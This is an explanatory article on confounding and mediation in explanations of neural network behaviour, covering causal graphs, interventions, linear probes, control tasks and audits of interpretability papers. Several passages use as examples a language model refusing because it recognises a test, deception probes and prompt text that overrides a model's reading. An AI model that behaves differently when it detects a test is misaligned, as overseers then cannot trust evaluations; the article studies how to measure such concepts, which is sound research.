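# Confounding and mediation in explanations of model behaviour: how to tell which concepts drive an output

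## What it means for a concept to drive an output or merely accompany it

Confounding and mediation come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from correlations. A confounder causes two things and so makes them correlate, although neither causes the other. Hot weather, for instance, raises both ice-cream sales and the number of burglaries. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. For example, a vaccine prevents illness through the antibodies it raises. Epidemiologists and economists use both ideas to study people. Researchers also apply them to neural networks, because explanations of a network's behaviour often name a concept. Someone might say that a classifier found disease because of a shadow on the lung, or that a language model refused because it recognised a test.

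A concept named in an explanation may carry the input's effect to the output, or it may only tend to be present when something else carries that effect. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, imagine a bird classifier whose explanation lists red plumage for every picture of a cardinal, although the crest drives the prediction. The explanation looks right because cardinals are red, but it is wrong about which feature the classifier uses.

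### Input, activations, output, concept

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and the numbers between input and output are called activations. If x is the input and f_l is the computation in layer l, the activations are a_l = f_l(a_(l−1)), starting from a_0 = x, and the last layer's values are the output. Anyone with the network's weights can record or overwrite any of these numbers.

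A concept is a property a person can name, such as "service is praised" or "this is a test", that an input may have and a model may represent. Concepts are more abstract than words or pixels. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) expect that if someone deleted a politician's name from a news article, a classifier could probably still identify the politician from the topics and phrasing. The name is only one sign of the concept, which covers all the related meaning in the text.

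To find out whether activations carry information about a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. They collect inputs with and without the concept, record the activations at one layer, and fit a boundary between the two groups. If the boundary is flat, the vector perpendicular to it is the concept's direction. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe this method in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the concept is decodable at that layer, which means only that it can be predicted from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

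### A restaurant review

In this example, a restaurant's quality Q is good or bad with equal probability. A review praises the food (F = 1) with probability 0.9 if the restaurant is good and 0.1 if it is bad. It praises the service (S = 1) at the same rates, and the two kinds of praise are independent given the quality. A model reads the review and outputs "positive" exactly when the review praises the food.

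Suppose an analyst who does not know this rule looks at the reviews that praise the service. Half of all reviews do, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule the chance that such a review describes a good restaurant is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. The model outputs "positive" when F = 1, so

P(positive | S = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

When the review does not praise the service, the restaurant is good with probability only 0.1, and

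P(positive | S = 0) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

In a batch of 1,000 reviews, the analyst would expect 500 that praise the service, 410 of them rated positive, and 500 that don't, 90 of them rated positive. The proportion rated positive is 0.64 higher among the reviews that praise the service. It would look like a solid finding that the model rates reviews as positive because they praise the service.

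Now the analyst edits the reviews instead of sorting them. She rewrites every review to praise the service, without changing the remarks about food. The output depends only on F, which is 1 in half of all reviews, so the share of positive outputs is 0.5. The share is still 0.5 if she removes all praise for the service instead. If she edits the food remarks, the share is 1 when every review praises the food and 0 when none does.

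| How the value comes about | Share positive at value 1 | Share positive at value 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S as found in the reviews | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| S set by editing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F as found in the reviews | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F set by editing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Finding and setting give the same answer for F but different answers for S, and the analyst cannot tell from the sorted reviews alone which case she is in.

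### The same example as a graph

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The restaurant graph has arrows from Q to F, from Q to S, and from F to the output, but none from S.

Quality is the confounder. The path from S back to Q and then forward through F to the output is called a back-door path because it begins with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. Such a path can make S and the output correlate even though neither affects the other. The correlation disappears when we hold Q fixed. The model rates 90% of reviews of good restaurants as positive and 10% of reviews of bad ones, whether or not they praise the service.

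Statisticians used to call a variable a confounder if it was associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) explains that this is too loose, because adjusting for such a variable can create bias. Suppose, ignoring quality, that some reviewers know the waiter and therefore praise the service, that others order the signature dish and therefore praise the food, and that either circumstance makes a review longer. Length then correlates with both S and the output. Among long reviews, reviewers who do not know the waiter are more likely to have ordered the dish. An analyst who compares only reviews of equal length will therefore find a correlation between S and the output that is absent from the full collection. VanderWeele and Shpitser instead define a confounder as a member of some smallest set of variables that removes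 the bias when held fixed. In the original example, Q meets this definition, and so does F, because S does not help predict the output once F is fixed. Only Q is a confounder in the narrower sense of a common cause.

Food praise (F) is the mediator, because any effect quality (Q) has on the output goes through it.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. In the graph, it deletes the arrows into that variable and keeps the arrows out of it. Once the analyst writes service praise into every review, S no longer depends on Q, and the back-door path is gone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this intervention is do(S = 1). Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: what we see, what happens if we act, and what would have happened in a given case if we had acted differently.

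The total effect of a concept C is the whole difference that setting it makes:

total effect of C = E[output | do(C = 1)] − E[output | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over inputs and the output counts as 1 for "positive" and 0 otherwise. For S the total effect is 0 and for F it is 1. For quality it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, all of it by way of F. A model that also counted service praise would send part of the effect of Q through S, and splitting a total effect into the part that passes through a given mediator and the part that bypasses it is the business of mediation analysis.

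*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines the total effect this way for image classifiers. The paper notes that the definition assumes someone can change one concept without changing any others. This holds for food and service, but it can fail for concepts that exclude each other. For example, nobody can make a vertical bar in a picture horizontal and also keep it vertical.

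### A trained classifier with the same structure

The restaurant model is hypothetical, but Goyal and colleagues produced the same pattern in a network they trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each image showed one bar. In one data set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The researchers controlled how the images were drawn, so they could recolour a bar without changing its position or width and compare the network's outputs on the two versions. The total effect of colour was zero. If the two orientations are equally common, an accurate classifier will still label 90% of green bars as vertical and only 10% of red ones, a gap of 0.8 that is not caused by colour.

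They then scored colour with TCAV, a 2018 method that uses a probe to find a concept's direction. TCAV measures the share of a class's training images for which a tiny step along that direction raises the class score. Colour scored 1.0, the maximum. On a second data set, with the colours balanced across the two orientations, colour scored zero, which matched the result of the intervention.

It is less certain why the method went wrong on the first set. Goyal and colleagues say only that the correlation probably misled it. Yeh and colleagues offer a more specific account, using a hypothetical classifier that depends only on an animal's colour, in a data set where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The direction that a probe learns for "cat" may then lie close to the direction for colour, making "cat" appear to matter. In the restaurant example, food praise and service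 praise agree in 82% of reviews, so a probe for service can reach 82% accuracy on activations that encode only food praise. Its direction would be the food direction mislabelled as service, and a step along it would raise the positive score. The bar experiment is a toy and cannot show how often this happens in large models, but its right answer is known, which is seldom the case in studies of real photographs or text.

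### A concept in the world and the model's representation of it

So far, "food praise" has meant a property of the review, which a person can check by reading and which exists before any model runs. The phrase can also refer to a pattern of activations that represents this property inside the model. These are separate variables, and a claim about one is not a claim about the other.

Papers differ on where they place the concept in the causal graph. For Goyal and colleagues, the graph runs from concepts to image to output, so the presence of a bicycle in the street is a cause of the picture. Feder and colleagues work with text and add a step between input and output, so that concepts shape the text, the text determines the representation, and the classifier predicts from the representation. Yeh and colleagues contrast the first graph with one that runs from input to concept to output, which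 fits networks designed to compute a score for each concept and predict from the scores. One intervenes on a concept by changing the image when the concept is a cause of the input, and by changing a number inside the network when it is a mediator between input and output. A concept can have both roles in the same model. For example, food praise in a review can affect the text, which affects the model's representation of food praise, which affects the output.

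A concept in a review and the model's internal representation of that concept can affect the rating differently. A model may respond to food praise by detecting a few stock phrases, without using the activations a researcher has labelled "food praise". It may have learned to represent service praise from some other task but not use that representation to compute the rating. A researcher can also set activations to values that no review would produce, and the resulting change in output then shows how the network behaves but not how it responds to reviews.

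Careful authors therefore say which variable they set. Rountree and colleagues, who treat concept representations as mediators, limit their claims to effects inside the network. They also build the network so that the input can affect the output only through those representations. An ordinary language model has no such guarantee, so researchers have to choose which internal parts to treat as mediators. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies interpretability research as a whole by this choice.

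### Why a fully readable network still has confounders

Confounding can affect explanations of a network's behaviour, even though a researcher can read and set everything in the network. An epidemiologist, by contrast, cannot observe every cause of a disease or order people to smoke. For a single input, confounding is almost no problem because, as Goyal and colleagues note, the pixels of a given image fix the output, and there is nothing left to correlate. But correlations appear when someone compares many inputs, and most explanations rest on such comparisons.

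Concepts in the inputs are correlated because they occur together in the world. Streets with bicycles tend to have cars, and good restaurants tend to have good waiters. The network does not produce these correlations, so even full access to its weights cannot remove them.

Confounding can also arise between parts of the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of activations that accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. Earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Suppose an early activation responds to violent vocabulary and feeds a direction in a middle layer. A probe uses that direction to predict "this is a test", because the test prompts in its training data contained many violent requests. The early activation also affects refusal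 by a separate route. The middle direction and refusal will then be correlated whether or not the direction affects refusal, and measuring them more precisely will not show which is the case. Researchers can test this by setting the direction to different values and letting the rest of the computation run. If the refusal rate does not change over the range of values tried, the direction accompanied the refusals but did not drive them.

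In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models that answer questions about medical images, where one misleading sentence in the prompt can override a correct reading of the scan. They wanted to find which attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input, were responsible. Ranking heads by activity would not show this, because something else, such as an ambiguous image, can change both a head's activity and the answer without the head affecting the answer. Instead, they ran each case with and without the misleading sentence and copied the internal state of one layer at a time from the clean run into the other, so that the misleading run no longer determined that layer's state. Within the layers that mattered, they scaled individual heads down to almost zero. Fewer than 1% of heads had a strong effect on the override while contributing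 little to ordinary answers, and interventions on the selected parts lowered the rate at which models followed misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. This is good evidence that these heads matter to the failure, but weaker evidence about what they represent, because scaling a head down removes everything it carries.

### What goes wrong when the explanation names a correlate

A correlate can be enough if the only goal is prediction. Anyone who guesses the restaurant model's output from the service remarks will be right 82% of the time, as long as the reviews keep coming from the same sort of place. Suppose they start to come from a town where bad restaurants train their waiters well to make up for the kitchen, so that 90% of reviews of bad restaurants praise the service and only 10% of reviews of good ones do. Now P(positive | S = 1) is 0.18 and P(positive | S = 0) is 0.82. The gap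 has changed sign even though the model is the same. Joshi and colleagues collect reported failures of a similar kind from language models, including probes that lose accuracy on new sorts of input and edits to a model that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased. Confounding is one possible reason for such failures, though not the only one.

A concept that merely accompanies an output can help predict it, but changing the concept won't change the output. A restaurant owner who persuades every customer to praise the service will still see only half the outputs come out positive. A developer can waste effort in the same way. Feder and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier for news articles whose outputs correlate with mentions of a particular politician. This looks like political bias, but the classifier may depend only on adjectives, which commentators choose according to whom they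 are writing about. In that case, replacing the politician's name while keeping the adjectives would not change the output, and a developer who retrained the classifier to ignore politicians would be trying to fix a bias that wasn't there.

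## Stating the claim, the quantity to estimate and the assumptions

The claim that a model uses concept C can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence. It can mean that C is decodable from the activations, that changing C changes the output on average, that changing C would have changed the output for one particular input, or that C carries the effect of something else, such as the wording of a prompt, to the output.

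### Four claims and the evidence for them

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual), with refusal by a language model as their example.

At the level of association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0) and tests whether the activations h at some layer predict the label, meaning p(y | h) ≠ p(y). If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not represent refusal there, and the layer may not compute it.

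At the level of intervention, she replaces h with a chosen value h̃, runs the rest of the network, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that setting this layer changes refusal on the prompts she tried. Setting other layers might also change refusal, and the effect might vanish on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

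The counterfactual question concerns a single run. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds on prompt x₀, a researcher might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that run but may not hold for other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues think that most published counterfactual claims are really interventional. Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps: infer from the observed run any unrecorded factors that shaped it, change the variable, and compute the new output with those factors unchanged. They say activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one run into another, performs only the second step. That seems too strict for claims about activations alone. Apart from the random choice of words, the prompt and the weights determine everything in the run, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed gives the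 counterfactual directly. Claims about concepts are still difficult, because to know what the model would have done if it had not represented this prompt as a test, for example, someone has to show which change in h removes that concept and leaves other concepts unchanged.

The claim that C carries the effect of something else raises both interventional and counterfactual questions. A researcher can intervene by fixing C's representation at one value, changing the prompt, and measuring how much of the effect remains. To split the whole effect into the part that passes through C and the part that doesn't, she usually has to ask the counterfactual question of how the model would respond to one prompt if C's representation had the value it takes on another prompt.

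### The estimand and whether the evidence fixes it

The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. Writing it down forces a choice between the four claims.

| Claim | Level | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| C is decodable from h | Association | Best accuracy on new inputs of a stated kind of probe that predicts C from h |
| Changing C changes refusal on average | Intervention | E[y \| do(C = 1)] − E[y \| do(C = 0)] over a stated set of prompts |
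| Changing C would have changed this answer | Counterfactual | Output for x₀ with C changed, compared with the output observed |
| C carries the effect of wording W | Intervention or counterfactual | The part of W's total effect on y that passes through C |

Identification means showing that the evidence and the stated assumptions together determine the estimand's value. For example, intervening on h identifies the refusal rate after someone sets h to h̃, but observing that h predicts refusal does not, because an earlier layer may affect both h and refusal.

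Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

### Drawing the graph

A causal graph shows readers which assumptions a study makes. To draw one, the analyst starts with the supposed cause and the output she will measure, and marks each variable as a property of the prompt or a pattern of activations. Then she adds anything that could affect two of the variables already in the graph, including factors outside the model such as the data set a prompt came from.

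Arrows between activations follow the order of computation. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running sum that every later layer receives as input. The analyst therefore draws an arrow from each layer to every later one unless she has a reason to assume that the direct effect is exactly zero. She then looks for back-door paths from the supposed cause to the output and decides how to block them.

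The two graphs most common in work on concepts make different assumptions. The graph concept → input → output assumes that the concept can affect the output only through the input, which is safe for a model that receives nothing else. It also assumes that someone can change the concept in the input without changing anything else that affects the output, which is much harder to guarantee. It does not require the model to represent the concept, so an effect measured on this graph does not show where in the network the effect arises.

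The graph input → concept → output has no arrow that bypasses the concepts. It therefore assumes that the chosen concept scores contain everything about the input that affects the output. Yeh and colleagues describe a way to test this, the completeness score:

η = (a_c − a_r) / (a_f − a_r),

where a_c is the best accuracy anyone can reach from the concept scores alone, a_f is the accuracy of the original model and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts suffice to match the model's accuracy. In one of their examples, a model takes m independent yes-or-no features and outputs whether an odd number of them are present. All m features together score 1. With any one of them missing, the rest score 0, because the missing feature decides the answer. A list of concepts that looks nearly complete can thus be useless for this purpose.

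Researchers can make the second graph true by training a new network that predicts only from concept scores, but when they change a score, they learn about the new network rather than the original model. In an ordinary language model, the text also affects the output by routes that bypass the chosen concepts.

### One variable in two roles

Whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder depends on the question. Suppose half the prompts in a set contain violent vocabulary (V = 1). An early activation pattern, H, marks requests as harmful and is on (H = 1) for 90% of the prompts with violent vocabulary and 10% of the others. A later pattern, T, which a probe labels as "this is a test", is on for 80% of prompts with H on and 20% of those with H off. The model refuses with probability 0.1 + 0.6H + 0.2V, so T has no effect on refusal. The graph has arrows from V to H, from H to T, and from both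 V and H to refusal.

If the analyst wants to know how violent vocabulary affects refusal, H is a mediator. Adding the vocabulary raises the share of prompts with H on by 0.8, so the total effect is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. If she switches H off in every run and then adds the vocabulary, refusals rise by only 0.2. Fixing the mediator has turned the total effect into a direct one. Anyone who wanted the total effect and "controlled for" H on general principle would have lost 0.48 of it. (In this model the direct effect is the same whether H is on or off. In a real network it may depend on the value chosen.)

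Now suppose she wants to know whether T affects refusal. The model refuses 72.8% of the prompts with T on and 27.2% of those with T off, but T causes none of this 0.456 gap. H is a confounder here because it affects both T and refusal, and the gap disappears when she compares only prompts with the same value of H. She therefore has to hold H fixed for this question, although she has to let it vary for the one about vocabulary.

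A collider is a variable that two others affect, like the length of a review in the restaurant example. Holding a collider fixed can create a correlation between its causes. Suppose a model refuses both harmful requests and requests for legal advice, and the two are unrelated among prompts in general. A researcher who studies only refusals has fixed a collider, perhaps without noticing, and in that sample harmless prompts are more likely than harmful ones to ask for legal advice.

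H could also be a collider. If a formal style switches H on too, and affects refusal by another route, sorting prompts by H makes style and violent vocabulary correlate. Setting H by intervention avoids this because it removes the arrows into H.

### Where confounding gets in

Confounding can enter through the data, through the measurement of the concept or through the intervention.

No method can separate two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, using only texts in which they always change together. This limit also applies to the sparse shift autoencoders that Joshi and colleagues recommend for learning concepts from pairs of inputs. The researcher has to find or write texts in which one concept changes without the other.

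Measurement can confound two concepts even when they are separable in principle. Researchers usually define a concept's direction by a contrast set, which is a set of examples with the concept and a set without it. Joshi and colleagues describe a contrast set in which the honest examples are also more formal. The resulting direction could equally be called "honesty" or "formality", so the label reflects the choice of examples as much as the model. They suggest testing the direction on several contrast sets that break the correlation in different ways.

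Human labels can be confounded too. Yeh and colleagues model the recorded concept as c = d + h(u), where d is the concept without bias and h(u) is the contribution of another factor, u, which also affects the input. For example, if bright light in a picture makes annotators more likely to tick "healthy", the recorded label is partly a measure of light, and a network can predict it from brightness.

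An intervention that changes more than its target variable can confound the estimate of that variable's effect. The intervention is then a common cause of the change in the target and of a change in the output that doesn't pass through the target. The result can depend on where the new activations come from or how strong the edit is.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected the 12 neurons whose removal mattered most when a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27% and also lowered it on new questions, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead replaced the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so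 they could carry little information about any particular capital. Setting them to zero removed a roughly constant signal that the rest of the network relied on, which is why the drop in margin does not show that they carry the answer. Replacing values with those from another question can detect this problem, which a random-neuron control misses.

### How often papers state their assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers, including several of the best known in the field. One coder judged each paper. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, although three offered partial checks.

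Lin and Liu also looked for "validation metric substitution", in which a paper offers a validation score as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score would support it. For example, a paper might report that a circuit (a subset of the network's components and connections) reproduces most of the full model's behaviour, and use that score to support a causal claim. Five papers made this substitution without caveats and three made it with caveats. The two papers that distinguished the score from the causal claim were both critiques of existing methods.

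In a second audit, two coders judged 30 papers from only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They again found no dedicated section on assumptions in any paper. Coders could hardly have found such a section without reading the main text, so this result, which Lin and Liu treat as their most robust, adds little to the ten papers that one person judged more fully. The counts of substitution, 19 of 30 under a strict rule and 26 under a permissive one, are also uncertain. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu chose both sets of papers by hand and do not offer the results as estimates for the whole field.

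Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of papers' claims with the methods behind them. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned one of Pearl's levels to the method and another to the language. Language models did the coding, and people checked part of it. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could be read as claiming a higher level than the method's, usually by one level, as when a paper reports a patching result and then says that a component "encodes" something. The share fell to 47% when the researchers set aside cases that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". They stress that the figure concerns wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

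The vocabulary is unsettled even within their paper. Their coding scheme lists "mediates" as a word for interventional claims, but elsewhere they class "this circuit is a key mediator" as counterfactual.

The remedy that Lin and Liu propose comes from econometrics, where authors of causal studies are expected to defend their assumptions. It has five parts:

- The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
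- If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that identifies it.
- A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
- For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
- The authors discuss what remains of the conclusion if the main assumptions fail.

For a patching study, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every causal route to the behaviour, that patching does not switch on a route that is normally idle, and that the measured score reflects the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could fill in such a section by rote, and they ask reviewers to watch for this. Even a perfunctory list would give critics specific assumptions to test.

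### Whether there is only one explanation

Even after a sound intervention, several explanations can still fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. The networks learned simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The intermediate steps differ, so these are rival explanations of how a network might compute XOR.

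The researchers tried both usual strategies. In the first, they searched for circuits that reproduced the network's outputs and then interpreted the neurons in them. They found many circuits that made no errors and many valid interpretations of a single circuit. In the second, they started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, each in several places.

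Studies of pretrained language models suggest the same thing, so toy networks may not be unusual in this respect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In another experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain who opposes Simba in *The Lion King*. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made a model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

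In some cases where the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer, either of two subsets with no neuron in common could also change it alone. This was true in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It happened mostly when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. The counts are based on the models' scores for the two answers, and Yavuz did not check these subsets by having the models write out their answers.

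These results do not undermine interventional claims. If setting a direction changes the refusal rate, it does so whether or not another direction would have the same effect. Calling that direction "the refusal mechanism" requires a further argument that rules out the other directions. The effect also does not show that the model needs the direction to refuse, since another route might take over if it were removed.

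Méloux and colleagues consider dropping the demand for a unique explanation and asking only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. This pragmatic standard is reasonable for a developer who wants the model to refuse fewer harmless requests and can adjust any component that has that effect. It is less satisfying for someone asking whether the model refused because it recognised a test or because it recognised harm, since both explanations can fit every prompt tried so far but predict different behaviour on the next one.

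### Two objections to causal claims

One objection is that the choice of variables is a matter of human judgement, so formal causal methods give a false sense of rigour. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* takes an example from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. Nobody can say whether obesity causes death without specifying how someone would change a person's weight and over what period, and each specification gives a different causal question. Similarly, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that creates no legal liability for the provider" are different variables, and causal inference doesn't determine which to study.

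The essay's reply is that researchers should make the judgement reproducible by defining each variable in ordinary language, having a language model apply the definition to texts, checking a sample by hand and publishing the labelling procedure with the code. A critic can then audit a hundred examples and propose a better definition. This seems right, and it limits the objection. People still choose what "this is a test" means, but once they have fixed the definition and the intervention, the change in the refusal rate is an empirical result. If two sensible definitions give different effects, the difference is worth reporting.

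Another objection is that useful proxies are enough. In a 2025 post on pragmatic interpretability, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would mean progress towards the real goal, and judge methods by their results on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. They point to probes that lost accuracy when the inputs changed. These probes were built on sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features).

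The reply works against the assumption that a good score will carry over to new conditions. It does not show that a causal account is always necessary, because a developer can also test a monitor directly on many kinds of new input. Joshi and colleagues concede that such testing is a partial solution, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict which changes in input will cause a failure.

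## Reading concepts from activations with probes

A probe can support only the weakest of the four claims, that a concept can be decoded from the activations. Researchers relied heavily on probes between 2016 and 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in those years, they catalogued the information in language models' activations, from grammatical categories to sentence length. Researchers now also train probes for truthfulness and deception, where misreading a probe's score matters more.

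### Training and testing a linear probe

For each labelled input, the researcher records the activation vector h at one layer and one position, often the last token (word or word fragment) of the prompt. A linear probe then estimates the probability that the concept is present:

p(c = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b to give the correct labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The network under study stays fixed. A simpler method takes the mean activation vector for inputs with the concept, subtracts the mean vector for inputs without it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction.

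The researcher tests the probe on inputs it was not trained on. If two thirds of the test inputs have the same label, a probe that always gives that label is 67% accurate, so 67% is the baseline. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random input with the concept above a random input without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A researcher who trains probes on 40 layers and reports the best one should choose the layer using data separate from the test set, because the highest of 40 noisy scores is partly luck.

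The weights of an accurate probe do not show where the concept is. Suppose one activation is h₁ = c + n, where n is noise unrelated to the concept c, and another is h₂ = n. The probe h₁ − h₂ recovers c exactly. It gives h₂ as large a weight as h₁, although h₂ on its own carries no information about c.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

If activations identify the current word, a flexible enough probe can memorise a label for each word. It will then predict "noun" accurately even if the network has no representation of nouns.

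Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave every word a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

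On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes would therefore seem equally informative if judged only by their accuracy on real parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered that accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, then the usual way to regularize a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

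*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, and the best model for the task purely memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite.

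The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. But in Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task at ELMo's first layer and, going by the reported selectivity, about 65% at the second. The score therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations. This makes selectivity more useful for choosing between probes on the same activations than for comparing layers or models.

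Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, replaced random labels with the labels of a different possible world. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training example gave the program and the starting and final grids, but not the grids in between. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's intermediate positions and directions. A probe could score well because the model tracks the robot, or because the activations only record the commands and the probe works out where they lead.

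To tell these apart, they swapped the meanings of the commands, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left, and worked out where the same programs would have taken it. They trained another probe, on the same model's activations, to predict these alternative positions. A probe that does all the work itself should find both sets of rules equally easy. The difference

accuracy on the true states − accuracy on the alternative states

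is therefore evidence of what the model has learned. In the terms of mediation, the rules of the grid world affect the probe's accuracy both through the model's training and through the probe's own training, and the subtraction is meant to isolate the route through the model. It works only if the alternative world is at least as easy to probe as the real one, which the symmetry of the commands ensures here.

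The correction reversed the ranking of the results. A probe with one hidden layer scored about 52% on states that the training data did not determine and about 48% on states that the data did determine. After the subtraction, about 4 points remained for the undetermined states and 12 for the determined ones. The method is hard to apply to ordinary text because it requires knowing what the data would be like if the world worked differently. Jin and Rinard point out that nobody can say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

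### Has the probe found a correlated concept?

Control tasks test for memorisation, so they do not detect confounding. The restaurant probe reached 82% for service praise by reading only food praise, without memorising anything. Held-out reviews from the same source will not reveal the problem either, because food praise and service praise are correlated there too.

The analyst needs a test set without the correlation. If she collects reviews in which praise for the service is equally common with and without praise for the food, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. She can also use counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs meant to differ in only one concept. The probe's output does not change when she adds praise for the waiter and leaves the food remarks as they were, but it does change when she edits the food remarks.

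If the probe fails these tests, it relied on a correlate, but the activations may still encode service praise. To find out whether they do, she has to train a new probe on reviews in which the two concepts vary independently. If the probe passes, she can rule out food praise as the explanation, but not any correlate she did not vary.

It is easy to overlook that a prompt's format can correlate with the concept being probed. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one meant to test deduction, one induction and one abduction (choosing the hypothesis that best explains some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout, so a probe for deduction could succeed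 by detecting that a question came from the LogiQA benchmark.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict the activations from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on the remainder scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. This result cannot support their conclusion that the separation was entirely due to format, because the benchmark's name and the type of reasoning are the same label here. Subtracting everything the name predicts also removes the difference between reasoning types, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the types perfectly. The paper also reports 33.3% accuracy from the number of options alone, which looks wrong. Only the abductive questions have two options, so the number of options should allow about 67% accuracy.

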